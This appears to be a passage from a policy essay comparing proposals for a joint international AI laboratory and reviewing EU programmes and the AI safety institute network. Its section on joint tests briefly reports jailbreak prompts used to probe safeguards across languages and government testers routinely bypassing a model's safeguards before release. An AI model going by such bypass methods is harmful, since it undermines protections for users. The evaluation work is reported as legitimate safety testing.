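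Before an experiment begins, the laboratory should also decide what it can publish. In 2011 an American biosecurity board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. By then the scientists had done the work and presented some of it at a conference. After months of argument, the board agreed to the publication of revised versions of the papers, and the journals published them in 2012.

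The licensing rule that Ho and colleagues propose could make matters worse. If members can profit from the laboratory's other inventions, they will want more of them, and its managers may favour projects likely to produce them. An AI safety laboratory would do better to give up this income, even if fewer countries joined.

### Drawing researchers away from developers

Like Chatham House, Ho and colleagues worry that a separate laboratory would take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Those companies also need employees who can recognise and deal with dangers.

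Whether the move is worthwhile depends on where the staff come from and how much they achieve. Let v be the value of a researcher's work at the laboratory compared with safety work at a company. Let d be the share of staff who would otherwise have done that company work, and assume that the others would have done nothing for safety. The laboratory adds to safety research overall if

v > d

If researchers from company safety teams are only 60% as productive at the laboratory as they were at their companies, it is still worthwhile when they make up half its staff, but does harm when they make up nine-tenths. Ho and colleagues hope that the laboratory's reputation, compute and model access would attract people who don't yet work on AI safety. If it mostly outbid companies for their safety researchers, it would have to make their work much more useful to be worthwhile, for example by publishing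 results that companies would have kept secret.

Their main remedy is to let company researchers hold a second post at the laboratory or advise it. Someone who worked there two days a week would bring up-to-date knowledge and still be available to her employer. Most scientists who use CERN keep their university jobs in much the same way, but universities don't lose customers when a rival's experiment succeeds. A part-time researcher from an AI company might have to publish a finding that reduced the value of her own shares, or might see a competitor's unreleased model. The laboratory could prevent this by keeping her out of experiments on particular companies' models. She could still help develop general methods, but full-time staff with no stake in any developer would have to test the models.

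Ho and colleagues add that the problem may shrink if safety becomes an established practice, separate from research and development. Accounting has gone through a similar change. Companies employ their own accountants and also pay outside auditors, and few people think either group makes the other unnecessary.

Companies might still treat a public laboratory as an excuse to cut their own safety research. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole (2000) reviewed several decades of studies on research in general and found that public money appeared to replace private spending in about a third of them, so such cuts are a real risk but far from certain. If a laboratory spent $100 million and companies cut $40 million, there would still be $60 million more research, although outsiders might be unable to do some of the lost work. Laws requiring developers to test their own models, as European law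 already does for the most capable ones, would limit the cuts.

### Getting current models and keeping them secret

Developers have good reasons to refuse access to their models. Ho and colleagues point out that a visiting researcher could copy a model's parameters, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Chatham House doubts that companies' promises to admit selected researchers will mean much without regulation. It compares AI with aerospace, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements.

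The suggestion that researchers could often use older models works for developing a way to trace internal reasoning, but an older model can't show whether a newer one has a problem that its predecessors lacked. Access that began when a model went on sale might also come too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its own models, so a laboratory would have needed access during that testing to have any chance of preventing it.

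Holding current models would make the laboratory a target for spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without a government's help, nobody may be able to stop a determined state from stealing model parameters. A joint laboratory would need that help too. The government that vetted its staff and protected its networks would probably learn a good deal about their work, and other members might reasonably wonder whether the laboratory was still neutral.

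Ho and colleagues would protect the models by restricting membership, dividing sensitive information among the staff and reviewing results internally. These measures might persuade companies to cooperate, but restricting membership conflicts with the researchers' aim of eventually admitting many countries and weakens the argument that rivals would trust the results. If the laboratory excluded China, the Chinese government would have little reason to believe a report that American models were safer than Chinese ones, and Chinese companies would have little reason to submit their closed models.

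It would be better to restrict who can handle the models but let all members check the tests. A small, vetted staff could work with closed models on the developers' own computers, so that the laboratory never held a copy. Scientists from every member country, including rivals, could write the test questions, watch the runs and analyse the answers. They would still have to trust the vetted staff that the tested model was the one the company sold. Hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a hard-to-fake record of what it has run, might eventually solve this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists it among the techniques for countries to explore, so a laboratory founded soon shouldn't count on it.

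## Designs for a joint laboratory that builds frontier models

A safety laboratory that studies other developers' models needs their permission and has little influence over how the models are trained. Some authors therefore want the joint body to build the most capable models itself.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because the model could gain dangerous abilities during training. Somebody has to watch the training and be able to stop it, but inspectors with the power to halt a company's work could do this without a public laboratory. Their second argument does require one. They think researchers could build AI whose limits people can understand and prove, but which would do less with the same compute than today's opaque systems. A company that built such AI would lose customers to rivals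 that avoided this "safety tax", whereas a public laboratory could bear it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs have little empirical support so far.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a similar worry about competition. Its first report, from 2024, calls reliable frontier AI an unsolved scientific problem that Europe can't leave to foreign companies seeking profit, or solve by regulation alone. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, points out that safety and security experts are spread across many rival organisations, so the best security engineer protects only one project, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

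| | MAGIC | Centre for Future Generations | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | None stated | €30–35 billion over three years | None stated |
| Members | Any state, though few would take part in the research | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The United States and its allies first, ideally everyone later |
| Private companies | No advanced AI, but free to build narrow systems | Partners, funders and licensees, with no vote | Participants from the start |
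| Decisions on release | Only after proof of safety, with no voting rule | A board of government representatives | Broad public and government input, details open |
| Benefits | Equitable shares for member states | Open models, licences and perhaps shared revenue | Worldwide access, often to weaker versions |

### MAGIC and the legal monopoly

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC ("Multilateral" in a 2023 TIME essay), would be the only organisation legally allowed to train the most advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out chips to AI developers, to block any training run above a set amount of computation. They would also keep a register of advanced chips and stop selling chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. According to *Taking control* (2023), capping everyone else's computation would let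 the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had used about 10²⁵, so the ban would have covered models that already existed. The leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 1,000 of them, reaching the limit would take

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

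A cloud company would easily notice a customer using that many chips for a month. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, after ten years one of those chips could achieve the same result in a month. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they acknowledge that this may eventually become unworkable. MAGIC would therefore have to find a safe way of building powerful AI before its monopoly became unenforceable.

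The consortium would start by trying to design models that it could prove safe and that matched the abilities of existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make its models more capable, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its first products would probably be scientific tools that cost little to share with every member, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

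Sharing the research itself would be riskier. One way to make AI easier to understand is to get the same performance from a smaller opaque component. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if this method leaked, someone could use it to make the largest models much more powerful. Staff would work in separate groups on computers without internet access, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

Because of this secrecy, most member states would give up the right to build advanced AI but couldn't see inside the laboratory that kept that right. They would have to trust its claim that a system was safe, yet the proposal doesn't specify who would judge the proof or how members could challenge it. It also sets aside how governments would reach agreement. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and a few other countries would ban large training runs at home and later turn their bans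 into a treaty. They also concede that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several independent groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten as an alternative.

### A European laboratory among competitors

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a laboratory that would compete with American and Chinese developers and could one day work on the most advanced systems in the world. It does not propose a ban. The laboratory's budget would be at least €10 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN's members contribute, and about €25 billion of the multi-year total would pay for data centres. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The Centre responds that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively little money, did well by using better methods. That is a fair reply to the claim that Europe has no chance, although a laboratory starting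 from behind would probably need more than one such success.

At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to the basic science of trustworthy AI, such as tracing how models reason and building systems with mathematical guarantees. The rest could go to large models, practical applications and hardware. The minimum for basic science is about €2.5 billion a year, about 25 times the estimated grants for AI safety worldwide. Governments could instead spend that sum on a joint safety laboratory and build no frontier models.

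The structure comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme director with a bold idea would spend three months refining it and defending it before independent experts. If the laboratory's leaders approved, the director would get money for five to seven years and wide freedom to choose partners. The Centre would be satisfied if only one programme in ten met its goal, provided the successes were important enough. At that rate, if programmes succeed or fail independently, ten would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and thirty would have a 96% chance. MAGIC has no comparable plan for spreading risk across programmes. Several generations of AI models would appear during a single ARPA-style programme, so directors would need to choose questions that would still matter at the end.

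Universities and companies in many countries would carry out the less sensitive programmes. A permanent team at a secure site would carry out any programme that might produce dangerous knowledge, such as new methods of hacking. This would let more countries share the work without giving all of them access to the most dangerous parts.

The laboratory would make its models available in one of three ways, depending on the risk. It would publish the weights of the safer ones so that small companies could build on them. It would license more dangerous ones to approved companies in return for help funding its research. It would keep the most dangerous on its own computers and charge customers for access. The Centre expects that these charges could bring in more than the research programmes cost, and that members could share the surplus. This would give the laboratory a financial reason to build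 the models it considers most dangerous. The board that approves major releases would also represent the governments receiving the money.

Board members' voting power would depend partly on how much their countries had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, but politicians would make the final decisions. The Centre defends this arrangement, arguing that AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would only invite influence behind the scenes. It also wants to avoid a long treaty negotiation by using a Joint Undertaking, a form of public-private partnership in European law. An earlier Joint Undertaking began work ten months after the European Commission proposed it, whereas CERN took nearly five years from the first public proposal to its convention coming into force.

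### Brundage's coalition of companies

Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has written a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and countries. He says the idea has a low "policy readiness level" and offers his own version as a sketch. His plan would begin with existing companies, because he doubts governments should try to replace what private firms do well.

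His coalition would work on security first. If companies pooled their best methods before they could protect them, thieves might pass those methods to the most reckless developers. He wants chips and data centres that could withstand attacks by even a powerful state. At this stage, companies might share a guarded site and its power supply but keep their own chips.

Next, the coalition's members would test one another's models for weaknesses, give outside scientists secure access to study them, and agree on rules for making AI more capable. The public would have a say in how much risk was acceptable. Brundage asks, for example, whether people would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. The members would wait until this was done before combining their compute, staff and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Brundage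 calls this the most dangerous step and expects progress to accelerate when it begins. Finally, the coalition would make the technology available around the world by offering remote access to its best systems and distributing weaker ones more widely.

Companies could join gradually. One might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. They could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed, so that no company takes a large risk alone. They would probably need special permission from competition authorities, since Brundage knows of no safety exemption in competition law.

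The United States would ideally lead, with Britain and other close allies joining early, along with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are important to chip production. Brundage thinks the coalition can't put off the question of China for long. Higher-stakes decisions would need agreement from more participants, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. He particularly worries that a country with a secret project could use its vote to slow the coalition while it caught up.

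He leaves open how members would make money from what they built together. This may be the most important question for the companies, because a leading developer would give up its advantage over rivals, which investors have paid a great deal for.

### Monopoly or another competitor

A laboratory with a monopoly could take its time. Brundage argues that if one project were far ahead, it could stop to solve a problem, because a small rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely. Governments could also halt one project more easily than several at once. But the monopoly would last only if other developers obeyed the ban, and states that refused could treat it as an attempt to dominate them, much as the Soviet Union viewed the Baruch Plan.

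A failed attempt could be worse than none. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the present race continues, m the chance under a successful monopoly, and f the chance if states try to create a monopoly and fail. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

(f − r) ÷ (f − m)

Suppose that r is 10%, m is 4%, and f is 13% because the attempt speeds up development or makes rivals more hostile. The attempt then needs more than a one-in-three chance of success. If the possibility that whoever controls the monopoly might use it to seize power raises m to 8%, the attempt needs more than a 60% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how people who agree about the danger of the race can disagree about a monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could do more harm than good.

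Brundage responds to the fear of concentrated power by arguing that where a technology is located doesn't determine who controls it. Electricity companies are often local monopolies, and governments make them serve everyone. CERN's machines are all near Geneva, but 25 states govern them. This is the best answer supporters of a monopoly have, but it is only partly convincing. A power company can't overthrow the government that regulates it, and nobody could use CERN's accelerator to conquer a member state. If a joint laboratory built AI that could defeat any army or computer network, member states' votes on its council would protect them only while the people running the system obeyed the council.

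A laboratory without a monopoly avoids most of these problems but adds another team to the race, which makes disaster more likely in simple models of AI competition. It might bid up the price of chips and prompt its rivals to spend more. If it published its models and methods, competitors could use them.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) favours a joint laboratory for "bridge powers", countries that would otherwise depend on American or Chinese AI. It argues that a joint project would help them preserve their sovereignty and influence the rules for AI. One precedent it cites is Airbus, which European countries built up to compete with American aircraft makers. Airbus is a better comparison than CERN for a laboratory of this kind, but it succeeded by giving airlines a choice of supplier and was not founded to slow Boeing down.

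The best safety argument for a laboratory without a monopoly is that it could pursue methods that companies neglect and prove that a trustworthy model can also be useful. The Centre for Future Generations hopes that the laboratory's example would encourage other developers to raise their standards. A laboratory could do this from slightly behind the frontier without putting much pressure on the leading developers. But it would then have to rely on companies for access to the newest models, like any safety laboratory, despite having spent tens of billions of euros on its own. A laboratory closer to the frontier would learn more about the most dangerous systems, but it would also put more pressure on its rivals to hurry.

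Brundage's gradual approach only partly avoids the problem. His coalition would compete with any important developers that stayed outside, and they might speed up to strengthen their position before joining. He replies that the first steps, better security and shared safety research, would be useful even if the coalition never grew large enough to dominate. His plan is therefore less risky than MAGIC, provided members don't pool their most powerful methods until enough of the world's leading developers have joined.

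### A laboratory with a monitoring agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed giving one laboratory a monopoly on building frontier models and having a separate agency enforce it by controlling chip imports. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute recommended a $15,000 grant for his work on the idea.

An agency alone would mostly offer countries restrictions, so the laboratory would give those that accepted them access to its models. The laboratory would have no power to stop rivals from competing with it, but the agency could deny them the chips they needed. The agency would also supervise how the laboratory shared its models, so the laboratory wouldn't decide alone who could use them. MAGIC lacks this important safeguard, though the safeguard would be weaker if the same few governments controlled both bodies.

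Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could supervise frontier AI because it needs enormous, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. He thinks international rules could therefore concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. In this later paper, the joint developer is a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership. It would start with a pilot project, use the results to decide how much more to invest, and only later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

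Starting small is sensible, since a failed pilot would do far less harm than a failed treaty. But import controls are strongest at the beginning, before other countries learn to make their own chips, and Belfield's plan leaves adversaries until last. Brundage notes that China is rapidly building an independent supply chain. The controls also don't affect chips that countries already have, so the United States, whose companies own huge numbers of them, would have to accept the limits voluntarily.

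### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to work out what the United States might accept. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the plan as work in progress. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers Intelsat a better precedent than CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

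The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead that would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. If rivals' compute grows fourfold each year, the length of that lead is

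lead in years = log(size advantage) ÷ log(4)

or about nine months for a run three times larger and 20 months for one ten times larger. The project could use that time only once, because rivals would catch up while it paused.

Members would need permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. They could get it by accepting checks that the new model couldn't automate much of AI research. This monopoly would be narrower than MAGIC's and easier for companies to accept, but harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to judge what a model could do as well as how much compute its developer had used. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* goes further and proposes speeding up helpful abilities while restricting dangerous ones.

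The United States would own 52% of the project, the other eight founders would share 15%, and 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The American government could decide most questions alone, but major ones, including the release of a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. At least five of the other founders would therefore have to agree with the United States.

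These limits on American power depend heavily on how votes are counted and what the treaty says. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough to pass a two-thirds vote on its own. The only remaining limit would then be the requirement that the founders approve separately, which the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits.

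Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These protections are much stronger than votes, but they would fail if the American government copied a working model before anyone noticed.

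The other founders might persuade the United States to join by offering money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today. It thinks they would become more realistic if governments believed that AI was about to improve itself very rapidly, but it doubts that American leaders will believe this.

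China could join later, and Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, cheap access to AI and a promise that the project wouldn't use it to violate their sovereignty. The profits give them a reason to cooperate, but the promise is harder to rely on. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage through AI could make states quicker to go to war in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. A project designed to stay well ahead of everyone else would give China good reason for that fear.

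*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes a less ambitious alternative, which it argues is more practical if AGI arrives soon. Private companies would continue to develop AI under government rules, and investors around the world could buy shares in them. This would spread the profits without a treaty to create a new laboratory. It might also weaken the race slightly, since an investor with equal shares in every leading company would gain little when one overtook another, though the companies' managers and the governments behind them would still want to win.

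## The record of existing joint AI bodies

No group of governments has yet founded a joint AI laboratory for either safety or frontier research. Since 2024 the European Union has given the CERN label to several programmes, most of which provide computing power. Nine countries and the EU have also formed a network of institutes that test AI models. This network is closer to a safety laboratory, but it has no building or common budget.

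### How the European Union has used the name

Ursula von der Leyen first promised a European AI Research Council in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. It would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She made the proposal in the productivity chapter of her political guidelines and introduced it by claiming that Europe already led the way in making AI safer and should now concentrate on innovation, so safety research was never the main purpose.

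Seven months later, at the Paris summit, she applied the label instead to the AI gigafactories, which were part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. The Commission still planned to set up the research council.

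In November 2025 the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which Science|Business describes as the Commission's way of keeping its 2024 promise. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) calls it a virtual institute. RAISE links existing centres and helps scientists use AI in their own fields, for example to improve cancer treatments or predict the effects of earthquakes. In October 2026 the Commission added a scheme through which companies and foundations can offer researchers models, computing capacity or training. Nvidia and Google DeepMind were among the first to join, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Under the scheme, CERN will work with the French company Mistral on a large AI model for physics.

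The Frontier AI Initiative comes closer to a joint frontier laboratory. The European Commission wants European companies and researchers to use it to build more advanced models. Its Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026, asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters. Academics could take part, but a private company had to lead each bid, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission promises an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages and performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

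EUROPA's prize is one year's use of up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Domyn also has its own cluster of 5,760 chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. That is less than 6% of the chips one large gigafactory would hold, so reaching the frontier would be a remarkable achievement. It would also create a safety problem, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

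### Announced, committed and spent

The announced sums are much larger than the amounts governments have committed. The programmes also overlap, since the gigafactories are part of InvestAI, so the figures below shouldn't be added together.

| Programme | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion, of which €50 billion public | Public share drawn largely from existing programmes |
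| AI factories (smaller centres) | €10 billion | EuroHPC lists €2.6 billion of investment in 19 sites |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion, of which €10 billion public | About €1 billion firm from the EU, no builders chosen |
| RAISE | €107 million for a pilot, plus €600 million for access to gigafactories | Pilot under way, no gigafactories to use |
| Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | Awarded to EUROPA |

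Private investors had pledged €150 billion of InvestAI, and the other €50 billion was public. A spokesperson for DigitalEurope, an industry association, told Science|Business that none of the public share was new money. The two figures for the AI factories may not cover the same costs or years. The €2.6 billion comes from slides that EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the partnership, prepared for bidders.

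The gigafactories show most clearly how much smaller firm funding can be than the headline figure. When the tender opened in July 2026, the plan had grown from four sites to as many as seven. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the €30 billion consisted of about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) found that the only firm EU commitment was around €1 billion, which member states were expected to match.

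The EU would pay up to €500 million for a site in one category and up to €1 billion in the other, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The tender allows for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. If the larger sums are for the larger sites and every site gets the maximum, the EU's share is

(4 × €0.5 billion) + (3 × €1 billion) = €5 billion

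Member states would match the EU's share to reach the advertised €10 billion. Only about a fifth of the EU's share is firm, and the rest depends on a long-term budget starting in 2028 that governments haven't agreed. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), public bodies will use even the firm money to buy computing time from the sites, rather than give construction grants. These purchases should make it easier for the builders to raise private capital.

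Officials once hoped to choose the builders of the AI gigafactories by the end of 2025. The 2026 tender at first gave consortia until 12 November. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December, then in early November extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027. Member states needed more time to approve the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho gives a later deadline of 30 December for large sites. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the November delay very regrettable. She said the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77.

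This isn't slow by CERN's standards, since more than two years passed between de Broglie's message and the first agreement between governments. But AI chips, unlike an accelerator design, become obsolete within two years.

None of these announcements gives a figure for AI safety research. The InvestAI text promises "trustworthy AI", and safety researchers may get time on the machines, but no share is reserved for them. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under European law, offered safety contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in evaluating dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. That is under 1% of the EU money firmly committed to gigafactories. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, by comparison, would reserve a quarter of its proposed laboratory's resources for the basic science of trustworthy AI.

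### Whether any of it resembles CERN

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of taking a popular idea and changing its meaning. They attribute CERN's success to a treaty, independence, a balanced council, funding that lasts for decades, people and equipment concentrated in one place, and visiting scientists who take what they learn back to their own countries. The gigafactories don't have secure long-term funding, and RAISE is deliberately spread out, though it might help knowledge to circulate.

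Hoos and Irgens' criticism is accurate, but they want a research centre mainly to restore Europe's technological sovereignty rather than to improve safety. A laboratory could have every feature on their list and still do no safety research. AI research also needs a single site less than physics does, because researchers can use a distant computer much more easily than a distant accelerator. The main thing they would lose without a common site is daily contact with one another.

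The Commission uses the comparison more loosely. Von der Leyen said that CERN lets the best minds in the world work together, and that she wanted researchers, entrepreneurs and investors to do the same in the gigafactories. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic. Bálint Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations gave a better defence in 2025. He thought gigafactories were the right vehicle because research into trustworthy AI needs a lot of compute. He is right about the compute, but the research would also need funding.

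### Switzerland's position and its own network

Switzerland, CERN's host, might be left out because the programme was normally for EU countries, the spokeswoman said. In spring 2025 the Swiss communications ministry was "generally open" to working together but had held no concrete talks about joining or hosting anything. Swiss universities had regained access to European research programmes that January, which gave their scientists a possible way into projects like RAISE. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared the EU might still exclude Switzerland from AI projects it considered strategic, as it does in cyber security.

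In January 2024 Switzerland's foreign ministry and its two federal technology institutes, in Zurich and Lausanne, launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. ICAIN gives researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers and expertise, with partners including Data Science Africa and a Finnish computing centre. It is more open to the rest of the world than the EU's programmes, and shows that countries can share compute without a treaty. But it aims to apply AI to development, in areas such as farming, so it offers little evidence about whether governments would share research on dangerous models.

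### The safety institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. Britain's AISI is the best funded, with an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which also says the government allotted it £240 million in 2025. CERN's members contribute more than ten times the £66 million each year.

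In November 2024 the institutes held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The members share methods and run joint tests, but each institute keeps its own staff and answers to its own government.

Governments then began dropping the word "safety". Britain replaced it with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also told it to resist foreign rules that the government considered burdensome for American companies. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the network's work more accurately,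 since the members had mostly been learning how to measure AI systems, and it may be easier for the American government to accept.

A joint safety laboratory would look for solutions as well as take measurements. The closest existing example of pooled funding for such work is AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's institute, charities and AI companies, and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The project works more like a grant fund than a laboratory, and some of its money comes from companies whose own models the research is meant to help control.

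### What the joint tests found

For the network's first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts that weren't in a text it had been given. This was a pilot to find out whether different institutes could get comparable results.

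In early 2025, Singapore's institute led the second exercise. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the other participants were Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The group tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu.

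The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were attempts to get the models to help with violent or non-violent crime, reveal private information or infringe intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language checked its judgements.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that relies on automatic scoring could therefore conclude that a model is safe when the judge is wrong. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture, more testing of the judge's instructions, and clearer guidance for the human reviewers.

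These were useful findings about method, but the exercise was too small to rank languages precisely. If the teams had spread 6,000 prompts evenly over nine translated languages and five types of harm, each combination would have had about 133. Suppose that a model fails on about 10% of them in each of two languages. Treating the prompts as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is

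1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 133) ≈ 7 percentage points

A single institute would have struggled to find reliable reviewers for all ten languages, so cooperation achieved something that more money alone might not have.

A third exercise, later in 2025, involved the same participants and tested AI agents, using both open and closed models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on hacking. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on which model did best, because the methods were still immature. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

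The most demanding joint tests involved only two countries. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Both institutes routinely got round Claude's built-in safeguards. Governments can therefore test closed models together before release, at least when they are close allies and the companies agree. The first two network exercises used open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's agreement.

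### Britain's access to American models in autumn 2026

Britain's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

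Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

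The motive is reasonable for a country whose computer networks a new model might be able to attack. AISI's early work on GPT-6 Astra fits such a policy only if American officials had finished with that model first or had made an exception. It is also uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 was withheld because of the request. The timing suggests it was, and Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* quotes Anthropic as saying it was coordinating with the American government to widen access. But Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

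On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports him saying that it was already evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House changed course after Narayan lobbied it. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives to talk. Both explanations come from British sources and don't establish what persuaded the Americans.

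The American request was about who should test first, which is less severe than the "ban" in some headlines. But a delay of a few weeks can have the same effect as a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September, during the dispute. Testers who get a model only after its release can still warn the public, but people are already using it. A government worried about security is also most likely to hold back the models with the most dangerous abilities, and those are the models outside testers have most reason to examine.

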